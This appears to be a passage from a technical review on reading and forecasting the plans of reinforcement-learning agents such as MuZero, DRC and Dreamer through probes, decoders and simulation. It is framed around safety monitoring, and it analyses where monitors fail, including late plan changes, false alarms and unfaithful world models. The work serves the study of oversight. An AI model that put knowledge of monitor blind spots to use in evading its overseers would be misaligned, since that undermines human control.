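Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a weak check on that finding. They gave groups of AI research agents the trained DRC network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the earlier paper. The groups recovered an average of 8.33 of the earlier paper's 11 main findings, and did better on findings about what probes can decode than on findings about interventions. The language models may have seen the earlier paper in training, although other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

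The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA did not improve forecasts about the blue tile. Chung and colleagues think these agents ignore the tile because it does not affect the reward. A follow-up test supports this explanation. When the predictor received the output of all three blocks of IMPALA's network instead of only the last, its event forecasts improved slightly, probably because the earlier blocks still encode the tile. The network seems to discard this information before the agent chooses an action.

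### A MuZero that predicts pictures

MuZero's plans helped the predictor forecast the event, but the study used a modified MuZero. Chung and colleagues replaced its world model with the dual network from *Thinker* (2023), in which one part predicts future states and rewards and the other predicts values and action probabilities. They also added a training loss that penalises the difference between each predicted frame and the real one. A rollout in this version is therefore a series of slightly blurred pictures of the board, including the blue tile, whereas the original MuZero's hidden states need not show what the board looks like.

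One practical reason for the change was that the same design could serve both the planning agents and the simulations described below. The added loss also makes the model represent details that don't affect the reward, which a value-equivalent model can leave out. The added loss did not make the agents play worse.

The 87% result therefore may not apply to the original MuZero. The action forecasts might still be fairly accurate, because the original search also produces a list of actions. The event forecasts are more doubtful, because the predictor would have to find the tile in a hidden state that may not encode it.

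The result is more useful as evidence about how to design agents. Designers who want to monitor something can train the world model to predict it, and Chung and colleagues suggest that this could help when a badly designed reward leads an agent to ignore something important. But the designers would need to know what to include, or hope that it appears in the frames. This approach can't be used with DRC or IMPALA, because they have no world model.

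### Reading the plan or simulating the agent

A forecaster can also run the agent in a simulation and watch what it does. Chung and colleagues compare reading the agent's inner state to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulating the agent to observing the animal's behaviour in an artificial world.

They tried simulation on DRC and IMPALA. The agent's policy picks an action from the current board, a separately trained world model predicts the next board, and the two alternate for five steps. The predictor then receives this imagined episode along with the current board. One episode is enough because the policy and the model are both deterministic.

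Simulating DRC and IMPALA worked very well because the world model was very close to the real game. It gave better forecasts than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. But this compares different agents, so it does not show whether simulating MuZero would work better than reading its plan. Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, which would have required a search at every simulated step and a world model that could run for ten steps instead of five.

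An accurate model is much harder to obtain for a self-driving car than for Sokoban. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the tests in three settings that make the world model worse:

- a much smaller model, with 32 channels in its recurrent blocks instead of 128, which imagined a box passing through a wall and left out the blue tile;
- random failures, in which the game replaced the agent's action with doing nothing 25% of the time, so that the agent gradually faded from the predicted frames;
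- a misleading display, which showed the agent up to one step from its true position, so that the agent vanished from the predicted frames altogether.

Action forecasts based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker generally lost less accuracy than forecasts based on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues point out that a search can produce a useful plan from inaccurate frames, as long as the predicted rewards and values are good. A simulated agent has to respond to the inaccurate frames, which may be unlike anything it saw in training.

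For the small model, there is probably another reason. MuZero plans with the flawed model, so the model's mistakes become part of its plan. If the model allows boxes to pass through walls, MuZero may plan to push a box through a wall and then try it. A forecaster who reads the plan will expect this. DRC does not use the world model, so the same mistake can only mislead someone simulating DRC.

These degraded tests are less conclusive than the main ones. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each type per setting because of the computing required. A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate forecast, since simulation started from a higher level. When actions fail at random, any method will lose some accuracy, because five actions in a row all take effect only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and a failed move will often change what the agent does next. For the blue tile,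 neither approach was consistently better, perhaps because both relied on models that often mispredicted the event.

The slides include a conjecture, placed before the results, that reading the inner state will probably work better than simulation unless the world model is very close to the real environment. The action forecasts fit this reasonably well, with the caveat that the agents differ.

A forecaster can sometimes predict a language model's actions from a short extra run of the model itself. *SPORK* (2026) uses this method to speed up AI agents by starting tool calls before the model has finished reasoning about them. Just after the model begins its response, a copy has to write a tool call immediately. In tests with the language model Qwen3-32B, the copy's choice of tool matched the original's eventual choice 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But the exact arguments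 of the call were much harder to predict. On the GAIA benchmark, the copy got them right only 7.6% of the time at the start, 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. A supervisor might therefore learn early that an agent is about to run a command, but not which command until it is nearly too late to step in.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) show in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that a trained forecaster can sometimes replace rerunning a model many times, which takes a lot of computing power. They ran reasoning models ten times on each question to see how often they repeated an answer, then trained a forecaster to predict this from the text of one run. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. The reruns supply the training labels, and after training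 the forecaster only has to read one run. But it reads the model's written reasoning, so the study doesn't test whether a forecaster can read hidden states.

### Plans that the next search replaces

A readout can correctly identify an agent's plan but still fail to predict what the agent will do. MuZero, for example, searches again after every action, so it doesn't have to follow the rest of its earlier plan.

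The later steps of a plan are particularly likely to change. In this study, MuZero was limited to 100 simulations per search, and Chung and colleagues counted every node the search passed through as one simulation, so following a path five steps deep used five of the 100. Because the search covers many branches, it may examine the fifth action only a few times. After the agent moves, it runs a new search with another 100 simulations, starting one step further on.

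Suppose MuZero plans to push a box right twice and then up, but its search has simulated the upward push only three times. After the first move, a new search simulates that push fifteen times and shows that the box would get stuck in a corner, so the agent takes a different route. The readout gave the correct plan, but the forecast was wrong because the first search had not yet revealed the problem.

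Chung and colleagues tested only five steps ahead. If accuracy continued to fall at the same rate, a predictor that predicts five actions correctly 87% of the time would predict 20 correctly 57% of the time (0.87⁴) and 50 correctly 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰). This is only a rough illustration, since the agent has far more choice in some stretches of play than in others.

Implicit planning agents also revise their plans. In some specially designed levels, DRC first plans to push a box where it would block a corridor, but changes the plan if it gets a few extra computation steps before moving. A change from a harmless plan to a harmful one is more worrying for someone who wants a warning. If the harmful plan first appears in the search immediately before the action, even a perfect readout leaves almost no time to respond.

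Designers could avoid some of this by making the agent commit to its plan. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), which also plays Sokoban, proposes several actions in a row and predicts what it will see after each. Once it selects a plan, it carries out all the actions before it receives new feedback, so anyone who can read the selected plan knows what the agent will do until then. But the agent can't react if something unexpected happens partway through, which would be a serious problem for a car.

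### Similar tests on language-model agents

Chung and colleagues recommended repeating the Sokoban experiment with other games and a wider range of agents, but no study seems to have done either. The closest later test is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through grid mazes, and trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten actions from its hidden states. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses.

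The best decoder predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, using hidden states from the end of the model's reasoning. It got the next five actions all right only 7.3% of the time, using hidden states from before the reasoning began. Random guessing would be right 25% and 0.1% of the time, so the hidden states contain information about upcoming actions. But random guessing is a weak baseline. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest, so a route-finding program given only the maze might have predicted them better than the decoder did. In Sokoban, the predictor given only the board and the current action got all five actions right 40% of the time.

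A language-model agent can also write its plan down. To test how long a written plan affects the agent's computation, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, compared the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B with and without the plan in its history, keeping its actions and observations the same. In text-based household tasks, the average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the two states point in the same direction. This doesn't show that the model lost the information in the plan, because the later actions and thoughts included in both versions may repeat parts of it. In a smaller test on Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

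Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which the agent later strayed from its plan. The difference fell below a low threshold an average of 4.45 steps before the agent strayed. They describe this as a finding made in hindsight, not a usable early warning.

### How many alarms would be true?

Chung and colleagues warn that a predictor may forecast an unsafe action the agent was not going to take, and people may then shut the agent down needlessly. Such false alarms could be very common if harmful plans are rare, even with a predictor that looks accurate. The rates in the following example are hypothetical and not from the study.

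Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars makes a million journeys, and a car forms a harmful plan on 1 in 10,000 of them. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful plans and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other journeys. It therefore detects 90 of the 100 harmful plans and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

Even if the monitor caught every harmful plan, still only about 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. If errors were independent, a monitor that required two alarms in a row would catch 81 of the harmful plans and raise about 100 false alarms, so 45% of its alarms would be true. But an agent's inner state may change little from one moment to the next, so whatever caused the first false alarm might well cause another.

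Whether a true-alarm rate of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what people do when they get an alarm. Slowing the car for a few seconds on 1% of journeys might be reasonable in order to catch 90 harmful plans, but stopping it in traffic would create new dangers.

Rare events also make the monitor hard to train. If harmful plans occurred in 1 of every 10,000 transitions, a dataset of 50,000 transitions, like the one in the Sokoban study, would contain about five examples. Designers would have to collect far more data or deliberately produce harmful cases, which might not resemble real ones. A predictor of actions does not have this problem, because every transition includes an action. Someone would still have to decide whether the predicted actions were harmful, perhaps with a simulator or a set of rules, and that check would raise false alarms too.

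## Decoding the hidden states of explicit world models

Chung and colleagues could forecast the blue tile from MuZero's plans because they had rebuilt the agent to predict images. The original MuZero predicts arrays of numbers, which have to be decoded to show where a planned move leads. Researchers have tried this for MuZero, Dreamer and newer agents whose world models generate images.

### Fitting a decoder or a probe

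Researchers can train the translator after the agent has finished learning or while it is still learning, and this affects what a successful decoding shows. They usually freeze the network before training a probe, so whatever the probe finds was already there. Guei and colleagues instead trained their decoder along with the rest of MuZero, so it could alter the hidden states, and an adjustable weight controlled how strongly. In the Atari game Breakout, the decoded frames were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and much better at 25 and above, so the hidden states of a MuZero trained without the decoder may contain less information than these frames show.

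To test an imagined state, Guei and colleagues encoded a position from a recorded game and ran the dynamics network forward on the moves that were actually played next. They then decoded the result and compared it with the real position after those moves. If the two match, the model has correctly predicted what the moves would do. A sharp picture alone is weaker evidence, because a decoder trained on thousands of Breakout frames could probably draw the walls correctly from almost any hidden state. Checking the parts that vary, such as the ball, is therefore more informative.

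### Drift between imagined and encoded states

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021), an early study, examined agents with hidden states small enough to plot. Its main example was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity fully describe its situation, and the agent's hidden state had four numbers. De Vries and colleagues encoded every situation and plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. The plot showed a curved sheet on which the original grid of positions and velocities was still largely recognisable, although MuZero's training does not require this. Training had also warped the sheet so that situations the car can quickly move between lay close together.

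They then traced one successful run through this space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded each real observation with the representation network h. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network g to predict the later states from the same actions. The predicted path ran through a completely different region, even though both paths represent the same run, and this happened repeatedly in other runs. It can happen because MuZero's losses never compare the two paths. They only train the prediction network f to give the right values and action probabilities from both, and g to predict the right rewards.

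This complicates the reading of plans, because a plan consists of imagined states, while labels are easiest to collect for real observations. Suppose h stores the car's velocity in the first of the four numbers and g stores it in the third. The prediction network can learn to handle both. But if a researcher fitted a probe to the output of h and applied it to a rollout, the probe would read the wrong number. Its excellent accuracy on real observations would not reveal the error, so she would have to fit and test it on imagined states too.

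The model could still track the car despite the drift. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by showing them the real situation only at intervals. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one real observation every ten steps, and one variant, trained to keep the two paths together, coped with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single repetition on a very small problem, but they suggest that imagined states can be accurate enough to act on even when they are encoded in their own format.

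### Decoded boards and frames from MuZero

Guei and colleagues trained a MuZero agent with a decoder on each of five full-sized games, then decoded states up to 20 imagined steps ahead. They also varied the number of simulations per move to see whether longer searches, which rely on more distant imagined states, made the agents play worse.

| Game | Decoded from the real observation | Decoded from imagined states | Effect of more search on play |
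|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9) | Stones accurate | Accurate for a few steps, blurry by 20 | Stronger |
| Gomoku (15 × 15) | Mostly accurate, some wrong blurry stones | Accurate for a few steps, blurry by 20 | Stronger |
| Pong | Ball visible but blurry | Ball and score may blur | No change |
| Breakout | Outlines match, ball missing | Paddle and bricks may blur | Weaker after thousands of simulations |
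| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman and ghosts may blur | Weaker after thousands of simulations |

In the board games, decoded positions stayed close to the real ones even when the model imagined the whole game from its opening position. In the Atari games, decoded frames stayed close only when the model started from a real observation five steps earlier. Training also used five-step rollouts, so the Atari models seem to have learned little that carries over to longer ones. Guei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to visual complexity. A Go board changes by one stone per move, apart from captures, whereas an Atari frame contains small objects that move constantly.

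The decoder also did worse on positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached. The decoded pictures showed stones in the wrong places and left out bricks and ghosts. They are therefore most trustworthy for the kinds of positions the agent usually reaches.

Dreamer's built-in decoder has similar trouble over long rollouts. In a test from *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022), DreamerV2 received 15 real frames and predicted the next 35. The decoded objects lost their shape, and some changed colour towards the end. Someone using such a rollout to find out which block a robot would pick up could easily misidentify the block.

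### How a search copes with wrong predictions

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages many value estimates. Suppose the true value of a move is 0.6 and four imagined states below it have estimated values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. The individual estimates are off by 0.2 on average, but their mean is exactly right. Guei and colleagues found this cancellation in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the model consistently erred in one direction, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks towards zero. They assume that it does, based on their measurements, but the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman suggests that this assumption does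 not hold in every game.

Averaging helps the agent more than it helps someone reading its plan, because the agent acts on the mean of many estimates, while an observer who decodes one imagined state gets that state's full error. The search can choose the right move for good reasons even when most of the imagined states in its tree are wrong.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real rewards. The predictions got worse as the actions departed from what the agent would have done, because its training data came from its own play. But the search rarely strays far from the agent's usual actions, because the score that guides it includes the action probabilities from f,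 which are higher for familiar moves.

If this is right, readouts would be least reliable for the plans people most want to catch. An agent about to do something for the first time is imagining states on which neither its model nor the decoder has had much training. He and colleagues also speculate that the model may mainly make the value and policy functions more powerful, much as additional layers would. In that case, some imagined states may be intermediate steps in a calculation and only loosely resemble predictions of the future.

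### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

Newer world models often predict the screen itself, which removes the need for a separate decoder but doesn't show how the models represent what is on the screen. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two of these models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete codes, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and uses a transformer to predict the next codes. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again, with shortcuts that carry detail past the bottleneck.

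Zhang recorded the hidden states of every layer for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. The probes were either linear models or small neural networks. Zhang reports their accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. The results below are for the best layer in Breakout.

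| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nonlinear probes did only slightly better, so Zhang concludes that both models represent the game in an approximately linear way. The paddle and the score are weak evidence for this, because a linear probe can read them just as well from the raw pixels. The ball is better evidence, but in IRIS, the network that compresses the frames already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises it by only 0.02. Most of what the probe finds therefore comes from the network that describes the present, not the transformer that predicts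 the future. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how things change over time, which a probe on single frames could miss.

DIAMOND also shows that a linear probe can fail even when a layer encodes the information, because a weighted sum may not be able to recover it. In one of its later layers, the linear probe for the ball's position had an R² of −0.27, while the nonlinear probe reached 0.91.

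Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses this information by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to a middle layer's hidden state, h′ = h + α·w, and measuring how much the predicted codes changed. Larger values of α produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96 for every quantity. Pushing along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball's.

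This is weaker causal evidence than the correlations make it seem. Pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also records the size of the change but not its content. It would be more convincing to push the hidden state towards "ball further right" and check that the ball in the next predicted frame had moved right by about the expected distance. Zhang describes the intervention as coarse and recommends more targeted ones.

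Zhang also studied the transformer's 40 attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier code. The heads were fairly selective, with attention as concentrated as if each drew equally on three to six of 17 possible codes. The four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen, perhaps because they track different objects. When Zhang replaced the codes one at a time, replacing the one that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. That code may not be the most important one for playing the game, however.

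### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Besides positions on the current screen, Dreamer's hidden state carries a memory of the episode. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a 2025 workshop paper, looks for the weights that store and use this memory. The method learns a mask that switches off most of the network's parameters while preserving its performance. Keeping as little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough for full performance on the task. Changes to the agent guided by the small circuits that remained altered its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

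The edits are better evidence than the masks, because a search over millions of parameters may find a small subset that can perform the task even if the full network performs it differently. The masks also improved agents that had not finished training, which suggests that choosing the right weights can add competence as well as reveal it. The successful edits indicate that reading Dreamer's memory might reveal something about what it will do. But the memory records what has happened, so predicting an action from it would also require knowing how the policy responds to that memory.

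### Does good control require a faithful model?

Several studies from 2026 test whether an agent that performs well must have an accurate world model, which would mean its decoded rollouts can be trusted.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what an accurate model would be. Let r(s) be the hidden state that the model assigns to the true state s, f the way the world really changes, and f̂ the learned dynamics. The model is faithful if different true states always get different hidden states and if, for every state and action,

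f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

The equation requires that imagining an action lead to the same hidden state as taking it and encoding what happens. MuZero's diverging paths in MountainCar violate this equation. A model that gives the broken and intact vases the same hidden state fails. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how closely the equation holds using latent rollout consistency, the R² between imagined and encoded hidden states after a given number of steps.

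One of their experiments shows why ordinary probes can't replace this measurement. They gave a planner a perfect simulator as its world model, with the true state as its hidden state, and then added noise to each imagined step. Probes still decoded the current state perfectly, because the noise didn't affect the encoding, but the rollouts and the agent's reward got steadily worse. Accurate decoding of the current state therefore doesn't show whether the imagined future is right.

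They also trained three kinds of agent on simple physical tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Agents that learned from images encoded positions well but velocities much less accurately. This error is hard to spot in a decoded picture, because a single frame can show the pole in the right place even when the model has the pole's speed wrong. When they supplied the true velocities to one agent, TD-MPC2, its consistency after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed.

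*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar measurements for its own model. The model learns without rewards, by making its imagined hidden states match the encoded ones over 10 to 40 steps. An agent then searches for actions that bring the hidden state close to that of a picture of the goal. The table gives consistency one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and the reward on each task out of a maximum of 1,000.

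| Model | Learns from reward | Consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | No | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | No | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 controls all three systems well even though its model's rollouts are mostly wrong after a second. In CartPole, world2vec fails the task, although its consistency there must be at least 93% for the average to reach 98%. A faithful model is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good control.

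These figures may exaggerate the weaknesses of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Random actions generated both the test episodes and world2vec's training data. The other two models learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, and the MuZero results from He and colleagues suggest that such models would predict better along the paths their agents normally take. World2vec's training objective is also very close to the measure of success, and the two studies share authors.

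In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents, froze their world models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. A policy trained in a good copy of Pong should play real Pong about as well as the original agent. With the new policies, however, DIAMOND's average score fell from 19.7 to −9.6, and the score of another agent, STORM, fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. They repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policies did worse than the original in at least 22 games.

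When an outside policy chose the actions, the images showed balls vanishing or reversing direction in mid-air, and a paddle disappearing. This happened even in DIAMOND, although Zhang could read the ball's position in Pong from another copy of DIAMOND with an R² of 0.98. Being able to decode the ball's current position therefore does not guarantee that the model will predict its next movement correctly.

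The rollouts looked consistent when the agents' original policies were in control. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a world model may serve mainly to produce extra training examples close to what the agent already does, while new experience keeps correcting the model's mistakes. To test this, they froze the models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts, but one of the other agents did not. Each agent came from a single training run, so the differences between them are uncertain.

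Like the Sokoban model that let boxes pass through walls, an unfaithful model can still reveal what the agent will try, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. If the model leaves out the ball, the readout may correctly show that the agent plans to move the paddle left, but not that it will lose the point.

### What each training loss keeps

A world model's training losses influence which of these problems an observer will face. The ball in Pong is a useful example because it is tiny on the screen but decisive for the result.

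In a game like Pong, a model that learns only from rewards, values and action probabilities, like the original MuZero, has to track the ball insofar as it affects the score, but can ignore the colour of the paddles. In practice, it may also miss things that do matter. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021), which introduced EfficientZero, argues that these signals contain too little information to teach a model how the environment works from limited experience, since a reward is a single number and is often zero. The paper also notes that when a player is going to miss the ball, it is easy to predict that the point will be lost but hard to predict on exactly which step. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps. No single imagined state has to encode the exact moment of the loss, so a readout might reveal that something will happen without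 revealing when.

Reconstruction makes the hidden state keep whatever is visible, roughly in proportion to how much of the image it fills. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 frame is about 0.1% of the image, so leaving it out adds little to the model's loss. This may be why the ball was missing from Guei and colleagues' Breakout frames. Lu and colleagues added a loss for the ball alone, averaged over its own pixels so that its small size did not reduce its weight. New policies trained inside four of the five models then played better, although the best average score was still only −1.0 out of a possible 21. The method requires designers to know in advance that the ball matters, and it does not extend easily to things that have no location on the screen, such as a rule of the game.

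Some designers see reconstruction as a waste of capacity. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) announces a version of Dreamer that does not reconstruct images, and argues that reproducing them can draw an agent's attention to rich but irrelevant detail. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two other versions without reconstruction, which tie the hidden state to a compressed encoding of the observation. If designers abandon reconstruction, Dreamer will no longer supply pictures decoded from its hidden states, and observers will have to fit their own decoders.

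A consistency loss trains the model to make its imagined next state match the encoding of the next real observation. In EfficientZero, this gives the model feedback on at least a few hundred numbers per step. But the loss doesn't specify what the states should contain. An encoder that turned every observation into the same hidden state would satisfy it perfectly, so designers add other losses or constraints to prevent this collapse. The loss also can't recover anything the encoder ignores. If the encoder leaves out a vase, the imagined and encoded states can match perfectly even though neither represents the vase.

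An observer's probe, fitted to real observations, is more likely to work on imagined states if training has kept the two in a shared format. De Vries and colleagues found that a consistency loss brought the paths of observed and imagined states much closer together. Guei and colleagues found that such a loss made the decoded frames markedly clearer for their Breakout agent but made almost no difference in Go.

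Combining reconstruction with consistency therefore seems sensible for designers who want readable rollouts, and so far it has not hurt performance much. With a decoder, Guei and colleagues' agents played slightly better in Go and Gomoku, slightly worse in Breakout and Pong, and better in Ms. Pacman. De Vries and colleagues' extra losses sped up learning in MountainCar but did not help on another small task. Ye and colleagues found consistency critical in most games when experience was limited.

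Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a hidden state should keep what its function requires and discard what interferes with that function, so more information isn't always better. Supervision can be one such function.

### Imagined futures and intended ones

Even a perfectly decoded imagined state may not be part of the agent's plan. A search has to cover bad futures before the agent can reject them. In a two-player game, it also has to include the opponent's replies, so the search tree of an agent that is trying to win will contain positions in which the agent loses.

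Guei and colleagues decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Of the ten positions they show, five could never occur in a game. In one, the model had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black had already won, but the search continued and White also completed a row of five. Someone who saw only that board might conclude that the agent expected White to win. The model's value estimate still favoured Black, and its estimates generally stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. The decoded images of impossible positions were blurry, which could help an observer recognise them.

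The visit counts provide better evidence of intention. MuZero chooses each action with a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the number of visits to that action and T is an adjustable temperature. Suppose a delivery robot's search visits the pavement route 40 times and the lawn route 10 times. With T = 1, the robot takes the pavement 80% of the time. With T = 0.5, the ratio becomes 1,600 to 100, so it takes the pavement 94% of the time. An alarm triggered by a trampled flower bed anywhere in the search tree would go off even when the robot was about to take the pavement. Chung and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving their predictor only MuZero's most-visited rollout.

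The most-visited path still shows side effects as well as the agent's aims. If the robot plans to cross the lawn, the decoded rollout may show both crushed flowers and a completed delivery, without indicating which one made the route attractive. Because the search is explicit, an observer could test this by replacing the imagined state after the crossing with one in which the flowers are intact but everything else is the same, then running the search again. If the robot still prefers the lawn by the same margin, the damage did not affect its choice.

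This test cannot be run on Dreamer, IRIS or DIAMOND, because their policies do not use imagined rollouts when they act. If such an agent has readable intentions, they are in its policy network or in the memory that the policy uses.

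## Probing and editing plans inside a Sokoban agent

Two studies have looked for a plan in the memory of DRC, the Sokoban agent that has no world model or search tree. In both, the researchers changed the agent's behavior by editing what they found. The studies agree much less about how the agent forms its plans.

### A network with time to think

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC to test whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. DRC is made of general-purpose components, so it has to learn any planning through training.

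The main component is the ConvLSTM, a layer whose memory is laid out like the board. In the agents described here, each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates the numbers at each square based on the previous numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC stacks several of these layers and runs the stack several times, called ticks, before each move. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so nine layers of computation come before every move. Another connection feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into the layers, which lets information travel quickly between distant squares. The memory also persists between moves, so the agent can continue a calculation it began earlier.

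The behavioural evidence that the agent plans is that it does better when it has to wait. Researchers block its first few moves while the network keeps running on the unchanged board, and call these blocked moves thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso notes in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that the network has never been trained to do this. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, with the largest benefit on levels with long solutions.

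Taufeeque and colleagues think waiting helps partly by preventing a disastrous opening move. But even without thinking steps, the agent took more than six steps on average to get its first box onto a target, so in many levels the extra time must have improved a later decision.

Thomas Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. The obvious first move is to push the nearby box onto the nearby target, but this seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if some calculation spreads along the corridor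 at a limited speed, though the test doesn't show what is being calculated.

### A label for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, because a move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares and DRC's memory has a place for each one. They defined two concepts:

- agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto this square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will do so next;
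- box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction it will do so next.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box stands two squares to the left of a target, and the agent will later push it straight there. For box push direction, the box's square and the empty square between it and the target are labeled "right", and the target is labeled "never". After the first push, the box's starting square also changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it. The researchers can assign these labels only after the episode ends, because the labels depend on what the agent does later.

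The smallest probes received the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. They computed a weighted sum for each of the five values and chose the value with the highest sum, which took only 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Baseline probes received the raw description of the same square, such as "wall" or "box on a target". Other probes received a 3 × 3 patch instead of a single square.

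The table gives the average F1 over the five values, using the agent's third layer. This averaging matters because most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never".

| Concept | Probe's input | From the hidden state | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
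| Box push direction | One square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square give almost no information about where a box will go. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, and the hidden-state probes still score much higher. They also gain little from the larger patch, which suggests that the agent stores most of the information about a square at that square.

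### How the decoded plan develops

Applying a probe to every square produces a map of arrows. In most of the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets. The maps often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and the routes for boxes are more accurate than those for the agent. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its map more accurately predicted what it later did.

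The order in which the arrows appear suggests how the agent plans. Some routes grow forwards from a box, while others grow backwards from a target until they meet a box or another partial route. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because each half covers less distance. If a route grows by one square per tick, connecting a box to a target ten squares away takes ten ticks from one end but five from both. The agent can also extend several routes in the same tick, because its layers update every square at once. MuZero's search, by contrast, follows one imagined path at a time.

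The maps also change in ways that suggest the agent checks its routes. In one level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes cannot reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows lead the other box elsewhere. In another level, the arrows first take a box through a corridor where it would cut off part of the board, but soon switch to a longer route.

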